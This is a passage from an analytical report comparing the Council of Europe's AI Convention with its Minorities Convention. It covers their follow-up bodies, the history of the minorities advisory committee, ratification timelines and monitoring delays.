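The more important difference is in what the follow-up body is for. Article 26 of the Minorities Convention refers expressly to "evaluating the adequacy of the measures taken by the Parties". The AI Convention contains no such phrase. Under Article 23, the parties consult one another with a view to, among other things:

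- making the treaty easier to apply, which includes identifying problems and the effects of declarations, such as those on private companies;
- making "specific recommendations" on how to interpret and apply the treaty;
- considering additions or amendments to it;
- exchanging information on legal, policy and technical developments;
- working with outside groups, through public hearings where appropriate.

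The Council of Europe's *The Conference of the Parties*, a short page on its website, describes the Conference as a mechanism entrusted with advancing the treaty's implementation and modernisation. Article 23 uses milder verbs, mainly "facilitating" and "considering", and does not task the Conference with finding that a particular party has fallen short. The power to make specific recommendations might extend that far. If one government reported that it had done nothing about private companies, the others could try to address a recommendation to it by name. The text neither provides for this nor rules it out.

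The treaty also sets no schedule for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must convene it if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. A small group of concerned governments therefore could not insist on a meeting.

Article 29 covers disputes between parties. If one country believes another's border police are using an AI system in breach of the treaty, the two must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and they can bring the matter to the Conference. They could agree to go to arbitration, but neither can force the other to accept a ruling. This is still slightly more than the Minorities Convention offers, because that treaty has no article on disputes. Article 29 may matter less between two EU countries, because Article 27 requires them to apply EU rules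 in their dealings with each other.

Like its counterparts under the Minorities Convention, the Conference will have no power to give orders, impose fines or hear complaints from individuals. The AI Convention relies on national authorities for that kind of enforcement. Article 14 requires parties to give people an effective way to complain to "competent authorities", and Article 26 requires each party to have independent oversight.

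### How the Minorities Convention got its expert committee

In 1995 the Minorities Convention's monitoring also looked weak. On 31 January, the day before the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, debated it and adopted the recommendation *Protection of the rights of national minorities* (1995). The Assembly called the treaty "weakly worded" and its implementation machinery "feeble", and warned that the monitoring might be left entirely to governments. It also objected that individuals could not invoke the treaty's principles as rights, and asked again for a protocol they could use in court.

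The Assembly had good reason to worry about the monitoring. Article 26 required the members of the advisory committee to have "recognised expertise" in protecting minorities but did not require them to be independent, so a committee of interior ministry officials could have qualified. The treaty also did not specify whether the committee could talk to minority groups, visit countries or publish anything. It left the committee's composition and procedure to the Committee of Ministers, which had a year from the treaty's entry into force to settle them.

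The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe therefore concentrated on the rules that the ministers still had to write. In 1995 it asked for a committee that was "as independent, effective and transparent as possible", with one member for each party and the freedom to use many sources and act on its own initiative. Its January 1996 recommendation, *Rights of national minorities*, added that the treaty's success might well depend on how the committee worked. This time the Assembly also wanted the committee to talk to minority groups and, in special cases, to publish its reports without the government's permission.

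The ministers' first answer, in April 1996, committed them to none of this. The Council of Europe's *Interim reply to Recommendation 1255 (1995)* (1996) described only how they would proceed. A group of experts would identify the options, the ministers' deputies would agree on the main points, and the experts would then draft the rules. The Assembly could send a representative to the experts' meetings. The ministers also confirmed that they had suspended work on the protocol on cultural rights. With no court procedure in prospect, the design of the advisory committee mattered even more.

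On 25 June 1996 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe sent a detailed plan, *Protection of the rights of minorities* (1996). The Assembly no longer asked for one member per party and instead proposed twelve to twenty experts, each serving a single six-year term. The drafting group held its first meeting a week later and its last in September 1997, according to the Council of Europe's *Ad Hoc Committee on the Implementation of the Framework Convention*, a list of the group's papers. The ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Resolution (97) 10* (1997) on 17 September 1997, more than four months before the treaty entered into force.

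The table compares the Assembly's requests with the first rules and the current ones.

| Subject | What the Assembly asked for | Rules of 1997 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts who sit as individuals | Independent experts who sit as individuals | Unchanged |
| Outside information | Many sources, on the committee's own initiative | The committee had to notify the ministers before asking for it, and they could object | The committee can ask for it freely |
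| Meetings with minority groups and NGOs | A dialogue with both | Only with a specific mandate from the ministers | Allowed; outside a country visit, the committee must notify the government |
| Country visits | No specific request | No provision | The committee decides whether to make one |
| Publishing opinions | 1995: with the government's permission. June 1996: when the ministers send the opinion to the state | Together with the ministers' conclusions, unless the ministers decide otherwise | Within four months, or six if the government obtains a delay |
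| Ministers' role | Normally to pass on the opinion without comment | To adopt their own conclusions | Unchanged |
| Missing state reports | No specific request | No provision | The committee can ask to start once a report is more than 12 months late |

The 1997 rules resolved the question of independence as the Assembly wanted, but they kept the committee under tight control. A few months later, the London campaign group Minority Rights Group International published an analysis, *The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (1998). The group considered the independence of the experts "of major importance". It also worried that governments would use the treaty's flexible wording to escape their duties, and noted that critics already saw the ministers' control of the monitoring as a serious weakness.

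Minority Rights Group International hoped that the ministers would treat the mandate for outside meetings as a formality. It urged the experts to visit every country regularly, so that a visit would not single out a government as a problem, and suggested that they could monitor a government even if it failed to send a report. Today's rules provide for both visits and monitoring without a report. They do not require the ministers to explain themselves whenever they depart from the experts' opinion, as the group also proposed.

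The biggest change is that opinions no longer have to wait for the ministers' conclusions before being published. Under the 1997 rules, an opinion normally stayed unpublished until the ministers had adopted their conclusions, so slow or reluctant ministers could hold it back. Now, if the ministers later leave out a criticism, a minority association can compare the two documents and ask why. The change goes further than the Assembly's 1995 request, which would have let the government concerned decide whether to publish the report.

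The reasons governments agreed to all this are less clear. Many of the 1997 rules match what the Assembly had asked for, which suggests but does not prove that its campaign helped. The treaty also made it harder for governments to do nothing. It required them to set up an advisory committee and gave them a deadline, and its explanatory report recommended that the monitoring be as transparent as possible.

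### Could the AI Convention develop in the same way?

The AI Convention leaves similar room for monitoring to expand. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure within twelve months of the treaty entering into force, and those rules will govern how parties report. The Conference could use them to set an interval between reports, require publication and invite comments from civil society groups, without governments having to amend the treaty. If the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2028, the rules would be due a year before the first reports, so the first parties would know the procedure before they had to report.

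Article 23(6) also allows, but does not require, the Conference to suggest to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise" to help parties carry out the treaty. An ambitious proposal would be a standing panel of independent specialists who read each report, question the government and publish an opinion, which would come close to the Advisory Committee. An occasional workshop with invited academics would also fit the wording.

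The AI Convention has a weaker starting point than the Minorities Convention had. In 1997 governments could argue about how free the advisory committee should be, but they had to create one. The AI Convention does not require them to create an expert body. If they set one up through Article 23(6), it would be less secure than the Advisory Committee, which a treaty article requires even though governments can rewrite its powers. Adding an expert body to the AI Convention by amendment would require every party's acceptance.

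The rules of procedure also need consensus, so a single party could block mandatory publication. Consensus may be easier to reach at the start, since only five ratifications are needed and the first Conference could be small. If its members were the governments keenest on the treaty, they could agree on demanding rules before more hesitant countries joined. But those countries might then stay out, or the early parties might keep the rules light to attract them.

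The AI Convention's parties also have little time to adopt their rules. The deadline is twelve months after entry into force, though they could gain time by preparing a draft in advance. The treaty sets no consequence for missing the deadline. For the Minorities Convention, about fourteen and a half months passed between the drafting group's first meeting and the adoption of the 1997 rules, and that work began well before the treaty was in force.

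So the AI Convention could acquire an expert committee, but the history of the Minorities Convention is not a strong reason to expect one, because it is a single case and that treaty already required a committee. Publication of the experts' opinions also became automatic only in 2019, more than two decades after the first rules. A similar delay would matter more for AI, since a government could introduce and replace several generations of systems in that time.

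### National oversight bodies and international experts

Article 26 of the AI Convention requires national oversight bodies, the only safeguard discussed here that the Minorities Convention lacks. Each party must ensure that these bodies work independently and impartially and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". The Council of Europe's explanatory report treats this duty as separate from the more general one in Article 8 to have oversight requirements for AI systems.

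A national oversight body could act much faster than the Advisory Committee in Strasbourg. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that wrongly marks hundreds of claims as suspicious. A claimant could complain to the competent authority, and the oversight body could ask for the system's records within days. If national law allowed it, the oversight body could also fine the office or order it to stop using the system. The Advisory Committee could not issue fines or orders to help a minority-language speaker, and its next regular review of the country might be years away.

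Much depends on national law, because Article 26 does not list the powers that an oversight body needs. It also describes the body's task as overseeing the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which in practice means the measures each government has chosen. If a government meets its duty on risk management with non-binding guidelines, or chooses voluntary measures for private companies, its oversight body may have little to enforce. The Advisory Committee has more freedom, because it can tell a government that the national law itself is inadequate.

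Separate national oversight bodies could also interpret the same duty differently. One country's regulator might accept a line in the terms of use as enough notice that users are talking to a chatbot, while its neighbour's requires a message at the start of the conversation. The Advisory Committee reviews all the parties to the Minorities Convention, so it can interpret a duty the same way for all of them and point to a solution that worked elsewhere. Only the Conference of the Parties could do this for the AI Convention, by making recommendations on interpretation.

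Someone also has to check that the national bodies are independent. A government may designate an existing authority, such as a data protection regulator, which could bring experience and trained staff. But the government could also give that authority many new tasks and no extra money. The other parties might notice this in the government's report, if the reporting format covered it, but they would be relying on the government's own account.

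National oversight is therefore likely to work best where a government already accepts independent regulators. Where a government puts pressure on them, outside experts would be more useful, but the AI Convention does not provide any. The Conference could reduce this problem through its rules of procedure, for instance by inviting national oversight bodies to report to it directly. The Advisory Committee can already seek information from ombudsmen and national human rights institutions without going through their governments.

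## How fast states ratified, and why

Neither treaty's monitoring can begin until enough states have ratified it. The dates only weakly support the idea that states ratify vague duties quickly because they give up little by promising to "endeavour". The Minorities Convention took three years to enter into force. The AI Convention needs fewer than half as many ratifications, but states are ratifying it more slowly.

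### The dates

Twenty-one states signed the Minorities Convention on the day it opened, 1 February 1995, according to the ratification table in the Council of Europe's 14th activity report. Romania ratified first, in May 1995, and Spain, Slovakia and Hungary followed in September. Over the next thirteen months only Cyprus ratified. Finland became the twelfth state to ratify on 3 October 1997, which brought the treaty into force on 1 February 1998 after the usual waiting period. By then six more states had ratified.

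The AI Convention received its first ten signatures in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, hoped that they would be "followed quickly by ratifications", Eunews reported. No ratifications followed for 20 months. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified two months later.

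On 28 October 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify the AI Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Its list for November, whose latest entry is from 9 November, contains no further ratification. The convention therefore has two of the five ratifications it needs, and one of the three that must come from member states. Even if three more states, two of them member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

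The Dutch government's list for the Council of Europe's AI Convention shows the United Kingdom and Norway as signatories that have not ratified, and France has not signed. Some websites nevertheless state that the treaty is already in force. For example, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes an August 2025 update that wrongly says the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway.

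The table compares the two treaties at the same age. The AI Convention reached 27 months on 5 December 2026, but its last figures come from official lists that stop about four weeks earlier.

| | Minorities Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1 February 1995 | 5 September 2024 |
| Signatures on the first day | 21 | 10 |
| Signatures after 20 months | 33 | 19 |
| Ratifications after 20 months | 5 | 0 |
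| Signatures after 27 months | 34 | 21 |
| Ratifications after 27 months | 9 | 2 |
| Ratifications needed | 12 | 5, including 3 from member states |
| Entry into force | 1 February 1998 | Not yet |

The treaties' different thresholds for entry into force make the gap in ratification speed look smaller than it is. Cyprus provided the fifth ratification of the Minorities Convention on 4 June 1996, and all five came from member states. Under the AI Convention's rule, the three-month waiting period would have ended on 4 September, and the treaty would have entered into force on the first day of the next month, 1 October 1996, 20 months after it opened for signature. The AI Convention had no ratifications 20 months after its own opening.

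### Was three years quick?

Mazzega's *Environmental ratification moves* collects the ratification dates of 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. The median time from adoption to entry into force was 4.4 years. The Minorities Convention, adopted in November 1994, entered into force after 3.2 years. Individual states also ratified it faster, at a median of about 3.3 years after adoption, compared with 5.1 years for the environmental treaties.

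By this standard the AI Convention is not late either, since the Committee of Ministers adopted it only two and a half years ago. But the comparison favors both treaties, because many of the environmental treaties were open to every country and needed far more ratifications than the five or twelve these two required.

Mazzega's figures also vary widely between treaties. The median ratification took 328 days for the Paris Agreement and 4,812 days, or just over 13 years, for the 1997 UN convention on shared rivers and lakes. The rivers treaty is a framework convention, according to its preamble, so general wording does not guarantee speed.

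Two other Council of Europe treaties offer a closer comparison because both contain firm duties to criminalize certain acts. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001 with the same threshold as the AI Convention, took 31 months to enter into force. The Minorities Convention would have taken 20 months under that threshold. The convention against human trafficking, which opened in May 2005 and needed ten ratifications, took just under 33 months. With a threshold of ten, the Minorities Convention would have taken 35. The loosely worded Minorities Convention was therefore much faster than the cybercrime treaty and slightly slower than the trafficking treaty. Two treaties can't settle whether loose wording speeds up ratification, but a large effect should be easier to see than this.

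Loose wording may have done more to increase the number of states that eventually joined than to speed up ratification. The Minorities Convention is in force in 38 of the 46 member states. That is a high share for the Council of Europe, where much of the treaty law affected half of the membership or less, according to a 2009 paper for its Parliamentary Assembly. But some of the 38 took a long time to ratify. The Netherlands signed on the first day and ratified ten years later, in February 2005. Latvia also took ten years, Portugal seven and Poland almost six.

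### The states that stayed out

Eight member states have never joined the Minorities Convention. Belgium, Greece, Iceland and Luxembourg signed without ratifying, and Andorra, France, Monaco and Türkiye did not sign. Iceland signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, more than 31 years ago. Andorra joined the Council of Europe on 10 November 1994, the day the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty.

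France and the other states that did not join are hard to explain if vagueness makes ratification easy. Malta and Liechtenstein joined while declaring that they had no national minorities, which left them with few obligations. France could have done much the same, so the burden of the duties was probably not its main obstacle.

France objects to the idea behind the treaty. Its governments hold that the French people are constitutionally indivisible, so no minority can have rights of its own. A duty to "endeavour" does not resolve that objection, because France would still have to accept that national minorities exist and are a matter for international law. Loose wording can make a duty less demanding, but it helps much less when a government rejects the principle behind the duty.

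### What the statistical studies measured

*Regional diffusion, EU conditionality and Council of Europe treaty ratification 1949–2016* (Reichel, Vink and Grimheden, 2020) is the broadest study of ratification at the Council of Europe. It covers all 221 treaties the organisation had opened since 1949 and its 47 member countries at the time.

The study used Cox regression, a method for explaining how long something takes to happen. Whenever a country ratifies a treaty, the method compares it with the countries that could have ratified but have not. If countries about to join the EU tend to ratify before the others, across many treaties, the model links coming EU membership to faster ratification. The "multilevel" version allows for data that come in groups, such as many decisions by the same country.

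Reichel and colleagues had three main findings:

- Countries about to join the EU were much more likely to ratify.
- Countries were much more likely to ratify when a neighbour did so at the same time, and this pattern was stronger among less democratic states.
- Ratification was especially strong in the first years after a treaty opened.

The paper interprets the last finding as a sign of joint effort by the states that had negotiated the treaty. If the AI Convention follows the usual pattern, more than two of the years when states are most likely to ratify it have already passed.

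The early ratifications of the Minorities Convention fit the other two findings well. Romania, Slovakia and Hungary are neighbours that ratified within five months of each other, Slovakia and Hungary only eleven days apart, and all three later joined the EU. Bernauer and Perrin, who studied European air pollution agreements, describe one way such influence could work. When one country ratifies, others learn about what the treaty will cost them, how it will affect their competitiveness, or how they will look if they stay out. But Hungary and its neighbours may also have ratified close together for a simpler reason. Large Hungarian minorities live in Romania and Slovakia, so each of the three governments was already watching how the others treated minorities.

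None of the three findings is about wording. Testing the claim about vagueness directly would require scoring how vaguely each of the 221 treaties is worded and checking whether the vaguer ones gained ratifications sooner.

Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, came closer to such a test. They examined how long states took to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020 and measured three features of treaty design. "Obligation" is how strongly a treaty binds its parties, "precision" is how exactly it states what they must do, and "delegation" is how much authority it gives to outside bodies, for example to monitor compliance.

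States were slower to join treaties with high obligation, but faster to join those with high precision and high delegation. Rivalry with another state also slowed them down, and there was only weak evidence that alliances sped them up.

Weak duties and vague duties are different, though critics of framework conventions usually treat them as the same. In the Minorities Convention's clause on language teaching, "endeavour to ensure" weakens the obligation, while "sufficient demand" makes it vague. If the disarmament findings also applied to this convention, the first phrase would make governments more likely to ratify and the second would make them less likely. A ministry's lawyers might reasonably prefer a duty whose cost they can work out before they recommend ratification.

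The finding on delegation is also surprising, since one might expect governments to avoid treaties that give outsiders power over them. The two framework conventions fit this finding, as the Minorities Convention, which promised an advisory committee, gained ratifications faster than the AI Convention, which leaves follow-up to governments and is gaining them slowly. But these are only two treaties, and they differ in many other ways, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

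There is also good reason to doubt that the results apply to human rights treaties. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, so exact rules and outside inspectors protect it. It gains no such protection when its neighbour agrees to hire more bilingual teachers. Onderco and Vignoli's study therefore weakens the general assumption that vagueness speeds up ratification, but it doesn't show how vagueness affects the ratification of treaties like the Minorities Convention and the AI Convention.

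### New members and EU applicants in the 1990s

When the Minorities Convention opened, EU leaders had already made respect for minorities a condition of membership, in June 1993, and many of the countries that wanted to join were also new to the Council of Europe. The thirteen countries that joined the EU between 2004 and 2013 ratified the convention faster than the fifteen that were already members when it opened. Half of the thirteen had ratified by December 1997, while the fifteen did not reach the halfway point until May 1999. By the enlargement of May 2004, twelve of the thirteen had ratified, compared with ten of the fifteen.

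Latvia was the only one of the thirteen to join the EU before ratifying. It joined in 2004 and ratified in June 2005, so ratification cannot have been an absolute requirement for membership.

Council of Europe membership was a second source of pressure. Croatia signed the Minorities Convention on 6 November 1996, the day it became a member, and ratified it eleven months later. According to the accession dates in Overheid.nl's *Statute of the Council of Europe*, Armenia, Azerbaijan, and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the Convention before they became members, Armenia two and a half years before. Doing so may have helped their membership applications.

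A rough way to estimate how much this mattered is to leave these countries out and recalculate when the treaty would have entered into force. The second row of the table removes the thirteen countries that later joined the EU. The third row also removes every other country that joined the Council of Europe in 1990 or later.

| Ratifications counted | Entry into force with 12 needed | Entry into force with 5 needed |
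|---|---|---|
| All | February 1998 (36 months) | October 1996 (20 months) |
| Without later EU members | July 1998 (41 months) | January 1998 (35 months) |
| Also without new Council of Europe members | September 1999 (55 months) | February 1998 (36 months) |

Without the later EU members, the treaty would have entered into force only five months later than it did. The first few ratifications would have been delayed much more, with the fifth coming from Germany in September 1997 instead of from Cyprus in June 1996. Removing the other new members as well delays the fifth ratification only slightly, but it delays entry into force, which required twelve ratifications, by another 14 months. The twelfth ratification would then have been Ireland's, in May 1999.

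The calculation is crude, because some of the countries it removes would have ratified without pressure. Hungary in particular had its own reasons to want a treaty on minorities. Some older members might also have ratified more slowly if the newcomers had not gone first. Mazzega warns against looking for a single cause behind any ratification, because governments rarely document or disclose their reasons. Still, the table suggests that the politics of the 1990s explain much of the speed with which states ratified the Minorities Convention, which leaves less of it to be explained by loose wording.

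After 27 months, only two of the long-standing members in the third row, Spain and San Marino, had ratified the Minorities Convention. The AI Convention also has two ratifications after the same length of time. It may look slow mainly because the Minorities Convention had a push for ratification that few treaties get.

### Why the AI Convention has few ratifications

None of the 27 EU countries has signed the AI Convention individually. The EU signed and ratified it as a body, and it already has its own AI Act on much the same subject. Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

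Countries that are now in the EU account for most of the gap in ratifications between the two treaties. They made six of the nine ratifications that the Minorities Convention gained in its first 27 months. Excluding EU countries from both counts, the Minorities Convention has three ratifications to the AI Convention's one, or three to two if the EU itself is counted.

It is less clear whether the EU countries are waiting for the Union or leaving the matter to it. If they were only waiting, some might have signed after the Union ratified in May 2026, but none had by early November. Six months is not long for a national government, but the lack of signatures fits the second explanation better. If so, the usual count understates the treaty's reach, because the EU's single ratification covers the territory of 27 countries in matters where the Union has the power to act. The three ratifications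 needed from Council of Europe member states would then probably have to come from the 19 outside the EU.

None of the seven member states that signed the AI Convention on its first day, including Norway and the United Kingdom, has ratified it, though this may not be unusually slow. Of the 21 states that signed the Minorities Convention on its first day, five had ratified it after 27 months. If each of the seven had the same five-in-21 chance of ratifying by now, independently of the others, the probability that none would have done so is 15%, which is too high to rule out bad luck.

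Pressure on countries that want to join the EU may still affect how fast they ratify. In August 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina's ambassador to the United Nations called the country an EU candidate, according to Federalna's *Lagumdžija* (2026), and two months later it became the first Council of Europe member state to ratify. But it ratified conventions on trafficking in human organs and on the protection of lawyers the same day, so the government may simply have been working through a batch of treaties. Albania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine also want to join the EU, and they have signed the AI Convention without ratifying it. Candidate countries had less reason to hurry while the EU itself had not ratified, so this explanation will be easier to judge in a year or two.

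The change of government in the United States explains less about the pace of ratification. The Biden administration signed the AI Convention on the first day. Donald Trump became president in January 2025, and the United States has not ratified the convention. But its ratification, like the EU's, would count only toward the required total of five. Other governments kept signing after Trump took office, adding ten of the 21 signatures, starting with Canada and Japan in February 2025.

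The United States could still have an indirect effect. A government that worries about its own AI companies might hesitate to accept new duties while the country with the largest AI industry stays out, the kind of signal about competitiveness that Bernauer and Perrin describe. The signature dates show no evidence of this, but they would not show whether a government had quietly put off ratification.

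A more ordinary explanation is that before ratifying, each government must choose its approach to private companies and arrange a national oversight body, which may require a new law or a larger budget for an existing regulator. Article 26 does not qualify the oversight requirement with words such as "endeavour" or "as appropriate", which would let a government ratify first and set up the body when it could afford to.

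## The Minorities Convention's monitoring record since 1998

The Minorities Convention entered into force in February 1998. Most parties have since completed five monitoring cycles, and many are now in the sixth. The Advisory Committee and the Committee of Ministers have issued opinions and resolutions steadily but often behind schedule, only partly because governments are late.

### What the experts and ministers produce

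Between June 2022 and May 2024 the Advisory Committee received 21 state reports, made 16 country visits and adopted 19 opinions, according to the Council of Europe's 14th activity report. The Committee of Ministers adopted 17 resolutions. The Advisory Committee monitors 38 parties and Kosovo, which has a separate agreement. Its 19 opinions were slightly more than the 16 or so it needs to adopt every two years to give each of them an opinion every five years.

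The committee has since adopted opinions more slowly. Its meeting notices and newsletters for the two years to May 2026 show 14 final opinions. Two of these, on Ireland and Lithuania, were already in draft in May 2024. The committee adopted eight more in 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *FCNM Newsletter* (2025), and another four by May 2026. It also adopted its next activity report that month, for presentation to the ministers on 23 September, according to the Council of Europe's *89th plenary meeting of the Advisory Committee* (2026).

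The most likely reason is that the experts met less often. They adopt opinions only at plenary meetings, and judging by the meeting numbers, they held eight in the first two years and six in the next two. Output per meeting hardly changed. A single difficult country can also take up much of a week. In February 2026 the committee set aside more than twelve hours for its draft on Ukraine, according to the agenda in the Council of Europe's *Meeting report 88th meeting* (2026). Over the five days of that meeting, it approved three drafts and adopted one final opinion.

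These figures all count documents and meetings, so they show that governments report and that the experts respond with advice, but not that any school has opened a class in a minority language. The 14th activity report lists improvements the experts have seen, such as bilingual official forms and more bilingual signs, but does not name the countries or link the changes to particular recommendations.

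The same activity report describes a "trend against minority rights". The experts write that some governments treat minorities as a security risk, and that some cut back teaching in minority languages in the name of integration. They regret that after 25 years they still have to make recommendations about people who live in cardboard houses or old wagons without drinking water or electricity. Conditions can evidently stay bad despite active monitoring, at least in some places.

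### How late governments report

The table shows when ten state reports were due and when the Council of Europe received them. All ten arrived between June 2022 and May 2024, and they include the last two reports of the fourth cycle, from Georgia and Montenegro.

| State | Due | Received | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 1 February 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 0 |
| Serbia | 1 September 2022 | 1 September 2022 | 0 |
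| United Kingdom | 1 May 2024 | 7 May 2024 | 6 |
| Georgia | 1 April 2022 | 31 July 2022 | 121 |
| Montenegro | 6 June 2022 | 8 December 2022 | 185 |
| Portugal | 1 September 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 255 |
| Poland | 1 April 2022 | 7 March 2023 | 340 |
| Azerbaijan | 1 October 2021 | 17 October 2022 | 381 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1 June 2021 | 31 August 2022 | 456 |
| Ireland | 1 September 2020 | 12 July 2023 | 1,044 |

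The due dates follow from the date the treaty entered into force for each state. The Council of Europe's calendar of future reports confirms seven of the ten. It gives no next date for Azerbaijan, Poland or the United Kingdom, so those three are based on the five-year rule. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report 83rd meeting* (2024) gives some support for the British date, because it lists 1 May 2024 as the deadline for Ukraine, where the treaty entered into force on the same day as in the United Kingdom.

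The median delay is 220 days, or just over seven months. This probably overstates the usual delay, because the table includes every state that was still in its fourth or fifth cycle and only two from the sixth. For six other states (Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Spain), counting back five years from the next deadline in the calendar gives delays of zero to six months. Including them lowers the median to 143 days.

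A delay of five to seven months is modest in a five-year cycle. But the duty to report has a fixed date, unlike the duty to "endeavour" to provide language teaching, so it is easy to check whether a government has met it. Eight of the ten governments missed the date, although the United Kingdom did so by less than a week. Vague wording cannot explain these late reports. Governments may have too few officials to write the report, or see little harm in sending it late, and either problem could also affect their compliance with the treaty's looser duties.

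### What one late report does to a cycle

A late report does not move the next deadline, so the delay shortens the time between one round of advice and the next. Ireland's fifth report, for example, arrived almost three years late, in July 2023. The experts visited in September and approved a draft opinion in May 2024, and the government had until 30 August to comment on it. When the committee returned on 6 November 2025 for a follow-up meeting about its recommendations, Ireland's sixth report had been due since 1 September.

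If Ireland had sent its sixth report on time, it would have had to describe its progress on recommendations before discussing them with the experts. In June 2026 the calendar still listed the report as due. San Marino's, due in February 2024, was also outstanding.

Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Ireland all submitted their reports more than twelve months late, so the Advisory Committee could have asked the ministers for permission to start without them. The experts visited each country only after its report had arrived, so this power did not lead to earlier visits. It may have helped to get the reports submitted, but the dates don't show whether it did.

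War disrupted the timetable for Ukraine. In May 2024 the committee's secretariat expected the country's report to be late, and in 2026 the committee covered the fifth and sixth cycles in one opinion. That was a sensible way to catch up, but Ukraine's minorities got one assessment instead of the two that the treaty's timetable provides for.

### The queue in Strasbourg

Governments that report on time may still wait a long time for an opinion. Of the 21 reports that arrived between June 2022 and May 2024, 17 had led to a final opinion by the end of May 2026. With the other four counted as pending, the median time from report to opinion was about 23 months, more than three times the median reporting delay by governments in the first table.

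| State | Report received | Expert visit | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liechtenstein | March 2023 | None | October 2023 |
| Denmark | March 2023 | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| Serbia | September 2022 | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Croatia | June 2023 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Poland | March 2023 | September–October 2025 | Draft approved May 2026 |
| Slovenia | July 2023 | March 2026 | Draft approved May 2026 |

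Some of this time is unavoidable, because the experts have to visit the country, write a draft and wait at least two months for the government's corrections. They can do all of this in ten months, as they did for Denmark. Liechtenstein's case took seven, but the country has declared that it has no national minorities, so the experts had less to examine.

Serbia submitted its report on the day it was due. The experts visited almost 22 months later, according to the dates in the Council of Europe's *Role of NGOs*, a page that tells civil society groups when they can submit evidence. Ireland submitted its report 34 months late, and the experts visited within about two months of receiving it. There may have been good reasons for the order of visits, but a ministry comparing the two cases would see no benefit in reporting on time.

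Long waits between a state's report and the experts' opinion also weaken the advice. The experts can gather newer evidence during a visit, so an opinion can still be useful when the state report is old. But during a two-year wait, the government has no new criticism to respond to and minority associations have nothing new to quote. For Croatia, the wait lasted 35 months of a 60-month cycle.

### The 2019 reform

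The Committee of Ministers revised the monitoring rules on 11 December 2019 to make them "more efficient and adapted to today's needs", according to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring procedure for Framework Convention reformed*. The new rules took effect in January 2020 and dealt with two old weaknesses: the two-year wait before the experts could ask to start without a report, and the lack of a fixed deadline for publishing opinions. The foreword to the Council of Europe's 12th activity report welcomed the reform as a way for the experts to work "in a more timely manner".

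The reform has clearly improved publication. For the 13 opinions the experts adopted and published between June 2022 and May 2024, the median time from adoption to publication was 133 days, and the longest, for the United Kingdom, was 168. The limit is four months, or six after an extension, so these figures suggest that governments mostly use the time they have and then can no longer delay publication. The wait for the opinion on Ukraine looks longer, since the committee adopted it in May 2026 and the Council of Europe (2026) announced its findings on 3 December.

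The British case shows why an automatic publication deadline matters. The experts adopted their fifth opinion on the United Kingdom in December 2022, and it became public in May 2023. A year later, the Committee of Ministers still had not adopted a resolution, and the British government had already sent its next report. Under the 1997 rules, which normally tied publication to the ministers' conclusions, British minority groups might still have been waiting to read the opinion.

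The ministers adopted a resolution within the period for 11 of the 13 opinions, at a median of about seven months after the experts had finished. All 11 opinions were public before the ministers adopted the resolutions. The 14th activity report states that resolutions now take significantly less time than before the reform. It gives no earlier figure, and the experts have an interest in a reform that strengthened their position, but a median of seven months is at least consistent with their claim.

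The confidential exchange over draft opinions is harder to judge. The experts believe that it has deepened their dialogue with governments. It also requires them to read each opinion at two plenary meetings instead of one, which is a real burden when there were only three meetings in 2025. The drafts on Croatia and the Slovak Republic, for instance, waited from February to May 2026 for their final reading. The committee has also asked governments to limit their comments at this stage to factual errors and points that need clarifying, which suggests that some had made substantive comments.

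Minority organisations have been less enthusiastic about the monitoring. In June 2024 FUEN, a federation of European minority groups, told members of the Parliamentary Assembly that the monitoring mechanisms of the Minorities Convention and of the Council of Europe's treaty on minority languages had weakened. FUEN's account of the visit, *EDF calls the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe to strengthen* (2024), gives no reasons for this claim and does not mention the 2019 reform. It calls for minorities' own experts and civil society to have a meaningful part in re-evaluating the standards of protection.

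The complaint has two plausible grounds. Minority groups have no part in the confidential exchange, and they wait years for opinions whatever the publication rules are. FUEN returned to the Assembly in 2026 and asked for a "stronger spotlight" on the monitoring results, which suggests a third possible ground, that the opinions are published but too few politicians read them.

The reform fixed the end of the process, where finished opinions could get stuck, but it left the middle slow and may have made it slower. Without comparable figures from before 2019, nobody can tell how much of the 23-month wait comes from the extra reading and how much from the small number of meetings.

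### How the experts made loose duties firmer

A government that has promised to "endeavour" can't know in advance how much effort will satisfy the Advisory Committee. After several monitoring cycles it has a better idea, because the committee repeats and refers back to its earlier criticisms. The committee also collects its views on what an article requires in general guides called thematic commentaries. The first four covered education (2006), participation (2008), language rights (2012) and whom the treaty protects (2016). The committee replaced the education commentary in May 2024.

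The commentary on participation addressed Article 15, which is firmly worded but doesn't specify the conditions states must create. Analitika, a research centre in Bosnia and Herzegovina, describes the commentary as the experts' interpretation of the basic standards for carrying out that article, drawn from their findings on individual countries' reports.

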